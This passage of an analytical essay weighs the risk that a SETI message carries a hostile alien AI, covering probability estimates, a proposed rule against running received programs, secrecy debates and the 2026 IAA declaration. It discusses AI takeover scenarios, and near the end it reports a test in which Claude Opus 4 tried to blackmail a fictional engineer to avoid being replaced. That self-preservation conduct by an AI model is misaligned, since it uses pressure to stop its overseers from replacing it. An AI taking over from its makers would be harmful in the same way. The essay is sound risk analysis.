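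Multiplying best guesses can mislead even when the factors are independent, as it does in the Drake equation. In a blog post, *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg extends the point to risks such as a pathogen escaping from a laboratory. Suppose the best guess for each of five factors is 1 percent, but the true value is equally likely to lie at any order of magnitude between 0.01 and 100 percent. The product of the best guesses is one in ten billion, but the average of each range is about 11 percent, and the product of the averages is about one in 66,000. Accounting for the full ranges in the Drake equation supports the skeptics, because the question there is how often the galaxy turns out empty. The size of a risk instead depends on the average, which a few bad possibilities dominate.

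Finally, the messages we receive are a biased sample of those that exist. A transmitter 10,000 times as powerful as the usual kind is detectable from 100 times as far away, so it can be detected throughout a volume a million times as large. If civilizations are evenly spread and only one in 10,000 builds such a transmitter, these transmitters will still account for 99 percent of detections. Turchin uses selection effects to answer the objection that aliens are too strange to predict. He says thinking oceans may exist, but we will hear only from civilizations that know radio and electronics and strongly want to be heard. Selection justifies higher estimates for detection and decoding, but it does not make the program more dangerous, because a strong signal can carry a weak AI as easily as a capable one.

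### How a scenario can look too likely

Adding detail to a story makes it seem more likely to people, even though it cannot raise the story's probability. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* compares two possible events during Joe Biden's presidency: Kamala Harris becoming president, and Biden being removed from office and Harris becoming president. The second cannot be more likely, since it is one of several ways for the first to happen. But the added detail supplies a cause, which makes the outcome easier to picture.

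The later version of Turchin's scenario has thirteen stages, and he calls each of them "logically convincing". If each stage had a 90 percent chance of happening, the chance of all thirteen happening would be 25 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be 5.5 percent. Turchin often writes as though a stage were certain once he has thought of a way for it to happen. For instance, he has "no doubt" that people would recognize the senders' pictures.

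To answer objections, Turchin assumes that ships are slow, that the seed AI is small and that most civilizations die out early. Each assumption is possible, but the attack requires all of them to be true, which is less likely than any one of them being true. He could reply that other attacks might work if this one doesn't. He would then have to account for those attacks too, and most face the same objections about senders and distance.

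The later paper concludes that the risk may be minor, but also that if SETI has any chance of success, there is a "significant chance" that the signal found will contain an alien AI. These statements are compatible because the second applies only if a signal is detected. Readers who miss that condition will find the paper much more frightening than Turchin's conclusion supports.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

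Even a skeptic who avoids all these mistakes may have made one that nobody has noticed. Ord and colleagues point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of the catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens, which is a thousand times the report's own figure. The total risk cannot be lower than this, however small the risk would be if the report were sound. Uncertainty could in principle lower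 an estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate that is already tiny can fall very little.

One chance in 1,000 is not a pessimistic allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. They also examine a safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared that it could produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The argument has about thirty steps and puts the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent.

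The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The argument relied partly on planets and stars having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and got a limit of less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. A mistake in a safety argument is therefore a reason to check it again, but does not necessarily mean there is any danger.

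Physicists have also quoted much smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The paper objects that the figure is not robust, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is much larger than the estimate itself.

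Leech's estimate of 10^-2008 is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, the model built on that theory, and the calculation. Leech's calculation contains an error, and the model of a sender who transmits random bytes is unrealistic, but neither fault would let a virus through. The assumption that matters is the background one that the sender knows nothing about human computers. If there is one chance in a million that a hostile sender has that knowledge, and one in a million that it then succeeds, the combined probability is 10^-12, which is tiny but still 10^1996 times Leech's figure.

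The floor depends on both factors, though, and people who invoke human fallibility often discuss only the first. The essay's estimate comes entirely from the second term in the formula, with 1 percent for P(not A) and 10 to 20 percent for P(X | not A). The 1 percent is a modest allowance for error, but the 10 to 20 percent is much harder to defend. Even if expansionist civilizations turned out to be slow and hard to see, an attacker would still have to exist, prefer a message to a ship, and fit a dangerous AI into its signal. Replacing the 10 to 20 percent with 0.1 percent would lower the estimate to one in 100,000.

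Several independent arguments make a stronger case than one, because each covers the situations in which another fails. A later study of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would keep an electric charge, and natural ones would get trapped in the Earth and stars, which have survived. If both arguments failed, the long lives of dense stars would still rule out fast-growing black holes. The skeptical case about alien messages has a similar structure, since the objection about program size still applies if people decode the message. If three fully independent objections each had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of all three being wrong would be 1 in 1,000. However, one surprise can defeat several objections at once. For example, an alien probe already in the solar system could learn how human computers work and transmit a large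 program at high speed.

### Pascal's mugging

Skeptics can reply that this reasoning would make it impossible to dismiss any invented danger. However foolish a threat sounds, there is some chance that the arguments against it are mistaken, and if the threat is extinction, even a tiny chance seems to require action.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), which takes its title from Yudkowsky's name for the problem, turns this worry into a story. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and says he will use magical powers to repay him. Pascal puts the chance that he will at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger therefore offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one such day. The expected gain is 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Before Pascal agrees, the mugger reminds him that "we are all fallible", which is also the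 premise of *Probing the Improbable*.

Ord and colleagues discuss a version of this objection. Their argument might seem to forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so will not destroy the world. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects dropping the pencil to a catastrophe, and that refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause one. The two possibilities therefore cancel out, which they would not do if there were a plausible mechanism.

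By this test, recording a signal is much like dropping the pencil. The recording could hardly take over a computer, and an unread message might equally contain a warning that would have saved us. Running an unknown AI is different, because a program that pursues its sender's goals could harm people who give it computing power and access to the outside world, and leaving it switched off carries no comparable danger. The possibility that the program is benevolent makes the case less one-sided, but it doesn't make the risk negligible.

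The mugger can also raise his offer as soon as he hears the probability, whereas the alien hazard threatens a fixed number of people, the roughly 8 billion now alive. The expected number of deaths therefore depends only on the probability. It is 80 at one in 100 million, and less than one ten-thousandth at the commenter's 10^-14. This limit disappears for someone who also counts all future generations. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* is set in a pub, where a mugger who wants a pint relies on the size of the long-term future, arguing from the minute chance that an everyday act will affect humanity's fate.

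Defenders of work on unlikely catastrophes often say that the probabilities are too high for the comparison with Pascal's mugging. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* likens the case for some of these causes to the case for voting, which few people regard as a mugging although one vote rarely decides anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a larger possible disaster justifies attention at a lower probability, and dismisses the mugging objection for AI because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". Today, that answer would work for alien messages only if somebody could support a figure like Turchin's 1 percent, and nobody has.

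Skeptics can therefore reasonably ignore the alien virus, although 10^-2008 is the wrong probability for it. They can also reasonably call the present risk from deliberate execution very small, because an attack requires a hostile sender, a detection and a compact AI, and there is no evidence of any of them. But nobody understands alien senders or the limits of small AI programs well enough to support a figure like 10^-14 for that risk. Human fallibility shows that the probability is above zero, but it doesn't justify 0.1 or 1 percent, because any specific figure also requires an estimate of how likely an attack would be if the objections failed.

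## Whether any precaution is worth its cost

A risk too small to worry about today can still justify a rule for later, because some precautions impose almost no burden until somebody needs them. Halting the search for alien signals would mean losing research every year, even if no signal ever came. A rule against running software from a message would restrict almost nothing until such a message arrived, and by then the low probability of a detection would no longer matter.

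### When the odds of a detection cancel out

Let p be the probability that astronomers receive a readable message this century, and q the chance that such a message leads to a catastrophe if nobody takes precautions. The catastrophe would kill L people. A rule against running received code before experts have reviewed it removes a share r of the risk and costs c in delay. Seen from today, the expected benefit of the rule is p × q × r × L. Its expected cost is p × c, since without a message there is nothing to delay. The rule is worth having if the benefit exceeds the cost, and p cancels:

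p × q × r × L > p × c

q × r × L > c

The probability of receiving a message, p, does not affect whether the rule is worth its cost, so skeptics do not weaken the case for it by showing that we are probably alone or that searches will probably find nothing. Evidence that dangerous programs are too large to send, or that senders are rarely hostile, does count against the rule because it lowers q, the probability that a received message is harmful.

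Suppose that L is the 8 billion people now alive and that the rule removes a tenth of the risk.

| Chance of catastrophe given a readable message (q) | Expected lives saved once a message has arrived |
|---|---|
| 10^-8 | 8 |
| 10^-3 | 800,000 |

Both values of q are guesses. The rule would justify years of delay if q were one in 1,000, but only a delay with little downside if q were one in 100 million.

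In the same calculation for halting SETI, p does not cancel, because the loss from halting the searches occurs whether or not a message comes. If p is one in 10,000 and halting the searches removed the whole risk, the expected saving would be 800 lives for the higher value of q and less than a hundredth of a life for the lower. Halting the searches would save some money, but astronomers would miss everything they would otherwise have discovered, including signals that could not hurt anyone.

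Drawing up the rule in advance also costs money now. With p at one in 10,000, the rule is worth 80 expected lives today at the higher q and 0.0008 at the lower, before subtracting any losses from delay. At an assumed $10 million per life, that is $800 million or $8,000. The lower figure would pay for a short meeting but not a research program.

### What the calculation leaves out

The value of r depends on how many people would otherwise run the program. Suppose that, on average, 20 of those with a copy would run it, and that the rule dissuades nine in ten of them. That leaves an average of two, so there is still an 86 percent chance that somebody runs it, and the rule has removed only about 14 percent of the risk. If the average were two without the rule, the rule would cut the chance from 86 to 18 percent. Such a rule is much more effective when few people have the message, which is the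 best argument for secrecy.

Delay could do great harm if the message offers something valuable. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that a received program would quickly lead to a medical discovery that saves a million lives a year. Waiting a year would then lose an expected 1,000 lives, and with r at 0.1 the rule saves more lives than it loses only if q is above about one in 800,000.

The loss from waiting may be smaller, because decoding would probably take years anyway and experts could review the early parts of a message while others worked on the rest. Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, also doubt that alien knowledge would be useful quickly. They compare it to a textbook on nuclear weapons given to medieval scholars, who would lack both the physics to understand it and the industry to apply it. People who wait can also still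 run a program sent in the message later, but they could not undo the release of a hostile AI.

A precaution may also have side effects. An official ban on running alien programs could convince some governments that such programs are powerful and worth having. The ban might expose SETI researchers to ridicule, as Carrigan's warning did.

### The options compared

| Precaution | Main cost | When the cost arises | Main weakness |
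|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | None | Never | The least cautious person with a copy decides for everyone |
| Not running received programs before review | Delay of whatever the programs offer | After a readable message | Some people will ignore it |
| Delaying publication | Slower decoding, and suspicion abroad | After a detection | Other observatories can record the signal |
| Keeping the source and content secret | Loss of outside checks, and rivalry between states | After a detection, though security measures cost money now | Secrets leak |
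| Destroying the message | Everything the message could have offered | After a detection | It fails if the signal repeats |
| Postponing or centralizing SETI | Lost or slower research | Now | Ordinary telescopes can also find signals |

Turchin cites an argument for doing nothing from the astronomer Alan Penny, who suggested that listening may be dangerous but saw no reason to stop, because nobody can determine the probability of harm. This is a reasonable defense of continuing to search but a poor reason to run a program received in a message, since someone who has no idea whether it is dangerous gains by finding out more first.

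Turchin calls postponement the best protection. He would suspend all deliberate SETI until humanity has its own superintelligent AI, or at least understands AI better. That AI could then screen messages as antivirus software screens files. He expected the wait to last only a few decades. But he reports that Alexander Panov, the physicist who proposed exohumanism, thought postponement would not work and preferred a single international program under strict rules. Turchin concedes that a suspension is unlikely because too many enthusiasts and independent groups are searching. People have not even stopped transmitting to the stars, though more people consider transmitting dangerous than consider listening dangerous. He adds that humanity's AI might fall victim to an alien AI that had developed for millions of years.

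His own scenario gives another reason to doubt that postponement would help. He thinks attacks work best between galaxies, and that over such distances ordinary astronomy would probably discover the signal before any SETI search did. A ban on SETI would therefore not block the most likely way of receiving the kind of message he fears most, unless it also covered much of astronomy.

### The case for restricting publication

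Turchin would amend the rules for handling a detection. Only the discoverers and a small group of trustees would know where the signal came from. They would not publish its full content, pass it to other institutions or keep it on a computer connected to the internet. Nobody would run a program from the message or build a device it described. If the message proved dangerous, governments would forbid people to record it again or to own equipment that could record it, and a satellite would jam the signal.

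Turchin, who put the extinction risk at 0.1 to 0.2 percent, asks for much less. He considers a ban on SETI unrealistic and openness usually good, but wants somebody to review a message before it becomes public. A later version of the argument, written for a video, describes a committee that could release the message or seal it for a few decades and then debate the matter again. Both versions criticize the 2010 declaration then in force, under which discoverers would publish a confirmed signal and any information in it. A short delay for review is reasonable because publication is irreversible, but anyone who knows where to point an antenna can record the message again. Turchin acknowledges that private dishes 1 to 3 meters across might be enough if the signal is strong.

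The link that Leech took from Carrigan can be used to estimate how much protection a secret location would give. On that link, an antenna the size of Arecibo's receives 100,000 bits a second. A 3-meter dish has about a ten-thousandth of the area, so with an equally good receiver it would collect about 10 bits a second and take 26 years to receive a gigabyte. A hundred such dishes working together, or a single 30-meter dish, would take about three months. A hobbyist could not easily obtain a large program this way, but many companies and governments could.

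The discoverers cannot keep the location entirely to themselves either, since other observatories have to confirm the signal.

### The dispute over secrecy

The main published debate about secrecy in SETI concerns human rivalry rather than hostile content. In 2020 Kenneth Wisian, a geophysicist and retired US Air Force general, and the anthropologist John Traphagan warned that states might fight over contact with another civilization. *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (Wisian 2020) summarizes the argument. Advanced alien science might let one country dominate the rest. Receiving and sending interstellar messages takes large installations with specialized staff, of which there are perhaps a dozen in the world. Coalition forces chose to destroy more sites than that in Iraq during the Gulf Wars, so a superpower might think it could keep its own access and deny everyone else theirs.

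Traphagan defended this forecast to The Daily Beast (2022), saying that "to think anything else is to be rather naive". Wisian was more guarded, telling the space magazine Supercluster only that such a conflict is possible and serious enough to plan for.

According to Wright and his coauthors, the 2020 paper recommends protecting observatories with measures like those at nuclear power plants and biological weapons laboratories, and providing security for the researchers and their families. These measures don't require hiding the data, and Wisian's own summary asks for binding treaties and for international observatories whose partners receive all the data through links that nobody can interrupt. He and Turchin both fear a race between states, but they draw opposite conclusions about publication.

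Wright and colleagues answer that no country could monopolize a signal. Large telescopes are expensive because they can observe many frequencies in almost any direction. Once astronomers know a signal's position and frequency, they can receive it with a single narrowband receiver and a dish that follows one patch of sky, unless it is so weak that only the largest telescopes can read it. Wright's group estimates that this equipment would cost tens of thousands to millions of dollars. Satellite operators already own many suitable dishes, and nobody could distinguish this use from their normal business. A ban like Turchin's on owning the equipment would therefore have to shut down radio astronomy and satellite communications.

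They also doubt that a secret would last, citing a mathematical model by David Robert Grimes that suggests large groups cannot conceal information for long. Spies obtained the secrets of nuclear weapons within a few years. Each exchange with even the nearest star would take at least eight years, which would give rivals time to build their own telescopes.

They worry mainly that secrecy could cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent. They agree with Wisian and Traphagan that states might act on a mistaken belief that somebody has a monopoly. Guards and restricted data at an observatory would encourage that belief, even if nobody there had found anything. They recommend publishing raw data as soon as possible, so that other researchers would notice if an observatory stopped. A committee that then withheld a message for review would draw attention to the message. They do support protecting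 the scientists, who may face harassment.

Most of this applies to secrecy about alien programs too, but Wright and his coauthors grant that a few insights, such as fusion technology and advanced AI, might give the recipient a deep and lasting advantage. They argue that countries manage such technologies through cooperation, as in the international fusion project ITER, whose members share the results. AI is a much weaker example of such cooperation, since states and companies compete over it intensely.

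Garrett identifies another gap in the rebuttal. The rebuttal shows that nobody can monopolize a conversation, but a message with useful content would start a race to decode and apply it, which one country or company could win even if everyone had the same recording. He thinks earlier writers paid too little attention to companies, some of which have the computing power, AI systems and ground stations to work on a signal alone. These companies would have no duty to tell anyone what they found.

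Even so, Garrett concludes that secrecy is riskier than disclosure. Other scientists need the data to detect interference, faulty equipment and wishful interpretations. A public scientific record would also let people check other claims against it when false decodings would be spreading quickly. Garrett does not expect every state or company to be open, since the scientists' rules do not bind them.

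Garrett's argument about error is convincing while astronomers are still establishing where a signal comes from. It is less clearly right for a message that contains a working program, because a rule against running the program can achieve less as more people obtain it. He recognizes that release is irreversible and that people may have to decide before they understand the hazards. However, secrecy would reduce the risk only if it held, which is unlikely because so many organizations could record a repeating signal. If it failed, governments would have the program and a reason to distrust each other.

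### What the 2026 declaration contains

The International Academy of Astronautics dated its new declaration June 1, 2026. Boyle (2026), in *SETI Panel Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'*, calls it the first major update in more than 15 years and quotes Garrett on the reasons for it, including deepfakes, automated misinformation and how fast an unverified claim can spread. The revision mainly responded to false reports of aliens and to the treatment of scientists who announce detections.

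The declaration has eight principles. The ones that bear most directly on a dangerous message are these:

- Discoverers should have several facilities and more than one organization check a candidate signal. They need not disclose these efforts until they have confirmed the discovery.
- After confirmation, they should promptly tell the public, scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Their report should include the underlying data and "any detected information content".
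- Researchers should preserve all relevant data, together with their methods and code, and distribute them to scientists internationally. At least two archives in different places should hold copies.
- Nobody should send a reply before international consultations have taken place.

None of the principles mentions hazardous content or the running of received programs. In context, the calls for "safe, reliable, and resilient handling of data" and for "precautionary protocols" to protect evidence are about preserving the recordings and preventing loss or tampering. Garrett told Cooper in January 2026 that the text, then still a draft, did not expressly address the risk, but that its archiving instructions would reduce it indirectly. It is hard to see how they would, because the hazard comes from what people might do with the data, and keeping it in two secure archives only protects it from loss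 or tampering.

The instruction to share code could even make it slightly easier to run a received program. Somebody who wrote an emulator to study the program might reasonably regard the emulator as analysis code and publish it with the results. Withholding it would not help much, though, since a programmer who understood the message could soon write another.

Openness is central to the declaration. In Space.com's *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI deepfakes* (2026), Garrett promises that if astronomers find a credible signal, "the public will know". A rule against running received programs would not break that promise, because people can publish a program without running it.

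The declaration's provision on replies is already a model for such a rule. A reply to a star 50 light-years away takes 50 years to arrive, yet researchers are to wait for consultations before they send one. A program could start to act as soon as somebody ran it, yet nobody has to wait before running one. The academy could remove this inconsistency with a sentence or two in the supplementary guidelines it plans to issue. The guidelines would be voluntary, like the declaration, and would not bind governments, companies or hobbyists, but they would give a cautious laboratory something to cite when an impatient sponsor asked it to go ahead.

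Garrett, who chairs the academy's SETI committee, wants guidelines on information-rich signals but does not propose specific measures. He lists executing instructions that people do not understand as a possible risk, and calls it one of the more speculative. He suggests learning from the oversight of dual-use research, which can serve both helpful and harmful purposes. He also asks whether confirming a signal and deciding what to do with its content should become separate decisions.

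Some people would rather wait for a detection before making detailed rules. Wright and his coauthors quote the lawyer Vladimir Kopal, who in 1990 advised against special legislation until contact had happened. This makes sense for treaties, whose contents would depend on the message. But a rule about running received programs is simple enough to write beforehand, and Garrett points out that people can think about it now without the pressure of a real signal.

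### Reading a message and running one

Hippke and Learned advise reading an alien message, because they expect the benefit to outweigh the risk. They are often cited as advocates of deletion because their abstract ends by saying that complex messages "would need to be destroyed in the risk averse case", but this describes what someone unwilling to accept any risk would have to do. They also think destruction could work only if a single site received the message once. If the message repeats, and perhaps even amateurs can receive it, containment is impossible.

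A reader of Schneier's blog objected that the paper does not explain how to weigh a very small chance of a terrible outcome. If a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the expected loss from reading a message is 80 lives when the chance of catastrophe is one in 100 million, and 8 million lives when it is one in 1,000. Hippke and Learned's advice to read the message is right if the expected benefit is larger than the expected loss. For a message that might end a major disease, the benefit could easily exceed 80 lives, but few people could claim to know that it exceeded 8 million.

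Most of the danger lies in running programs, however, and much can be read without doing so, including pictures, elementary lessons and plain text. Compressed material is harder to classify, since Hippke and Learned are right that a decompression procedure is code. A rule against carrying out any procedure from the message would make much of it unreadable, and the loss from delay would be far greater than "almost nothing". We would lose less under a rule against running programs whose behavior nobody understands.

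That line is not always clear. The Chaffins had to apply a procedure from the simulated message 6,625 times to see its picture, and they understood every step. But a universal machine can also have very simple rules, with all the complexity in the data it works on. Reviewers would have to work out what the data could make the machine do, and they would sometimes get it wrong. The rule could still stop people from starting an obvious AI on the day they decoded it.

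### Human-built AI as the nearer danger

Schneier's only response to Hippke and Learned was that malicious AIs are more likely to enslave us, and Cooper similarly calls human-built AI "a far more real and immediate risk". Cooper mentions a test by the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. The comparison is fair because human-built AI already exists, while the alien kind requires a long series of events for which there is no evidence.

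This is a good reason to spend research money and expert attention on human-built AI first. It also counts against burdensome precautions such as guarded observatories or a worldwide suspension of SETI. It has little force against a rule that a committee can write in a few days, because writing one barely takes time from other work, and a less likely danger can still justify that small effort.

Human-built AI might also destroy civilization before any message arrives. That would make the rule less valuable as seen from today by lowering p, but p cancels. If a message does arrive, there will still be people to receive it.

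Cooper's own analogy supports adopting a rule that takes little effort to follow. He compares SETI to crossing a road, which is safe enough for people who follow the rules, but notes that no rules exist for managing the risk from SETI.

### Messages that might help

An alien message could also prevent a catastrophe. Turchin imagines a warning that a certain physics experiment has destroyed other civilizations, though he adds that the warning might be a trick to deprive us of a technology. He also imagines altruists who know that most young civilizations destroy themselves and who send a friendly AI to save them.

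People can use a warning just by reading it, so a rule against running alien programs would not suppress it, though strict secrecy might keep it from the physicists who needed it. But a friendly AI helps only if somebody runs it. Turchin's fiftyfold gain from doing so depends on humanity having only a 1 percent chance of surviving on its own. If that chance were 90 percent, running the same program, which is equally likely to save or destroy humanity, would cut it to 50 percent. Running the program improves humanity's chances only if the program is more likely to be friendly than humanity is to survive without it.

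Whether to review the program first is a separate question. Let s be the chance that the program is friendly, b humanity's chance of surviving the century without it, and h the chance of perishing during the year that a review takes. Suppose, generously, that the reviewers recognize every hostile program and never reject a friendly one. The chance of survival with a review is:

(1 − h) × s + (1 − s) × b

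Without a review, the chance of survival is s. In Turchin's example, if the danger is the same every year, h is about 4.5 percent. Waiting then lowers the chance of survival from 50 percent to about 48, because humanity would almost certainly die out even if it rejected a hostile program. If humanity's chance of surviving on its own is 50 percent, h is only 0.7 percent, and the review raises the chance of survival from 50 percent to about 75. With these assumptions, a perfect review is worth a year's wait for anyone who puts humanity's chance on its own above about 3 percent. If the review caught only one hostile program in ten, it would be worth the wait for anyone who puts that chance above about 17 percent.

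Turchin's example is therefore an exception to the rule, but only for people who are nearly certain that humanity is doomed and have good reason to think the program has an even chance of being friendly.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has made a related argument in online discussions. If humanity is likely to build a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, then a message from space could be a last chance. The outcome is bad if the aliens' AI is misaligned too. But if it serves its makers well, Christiano thinks we should be content for it to take over Earth, since we could as easily have been in their place. On this view, listening is beneficial if our prospects with AI are worse than the average civilization's. Other participants were skeptical, and the essay on SETI risk predicts that humans will align their own AI.

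Many people would reject the premise that rule by a stranger's AI is acceptable, and the calculation with 8 billion lives counts the loss of humanity as a loss no matter who benefits. The senders we hear from may also be worse than average, if aggressive civilizations transmit more. Even someone who accepts Christiano's argument has a reason to delay running an alien program. The argument depends on how well humanity's own AI turns out, and people who wait will know more about that when they decide.
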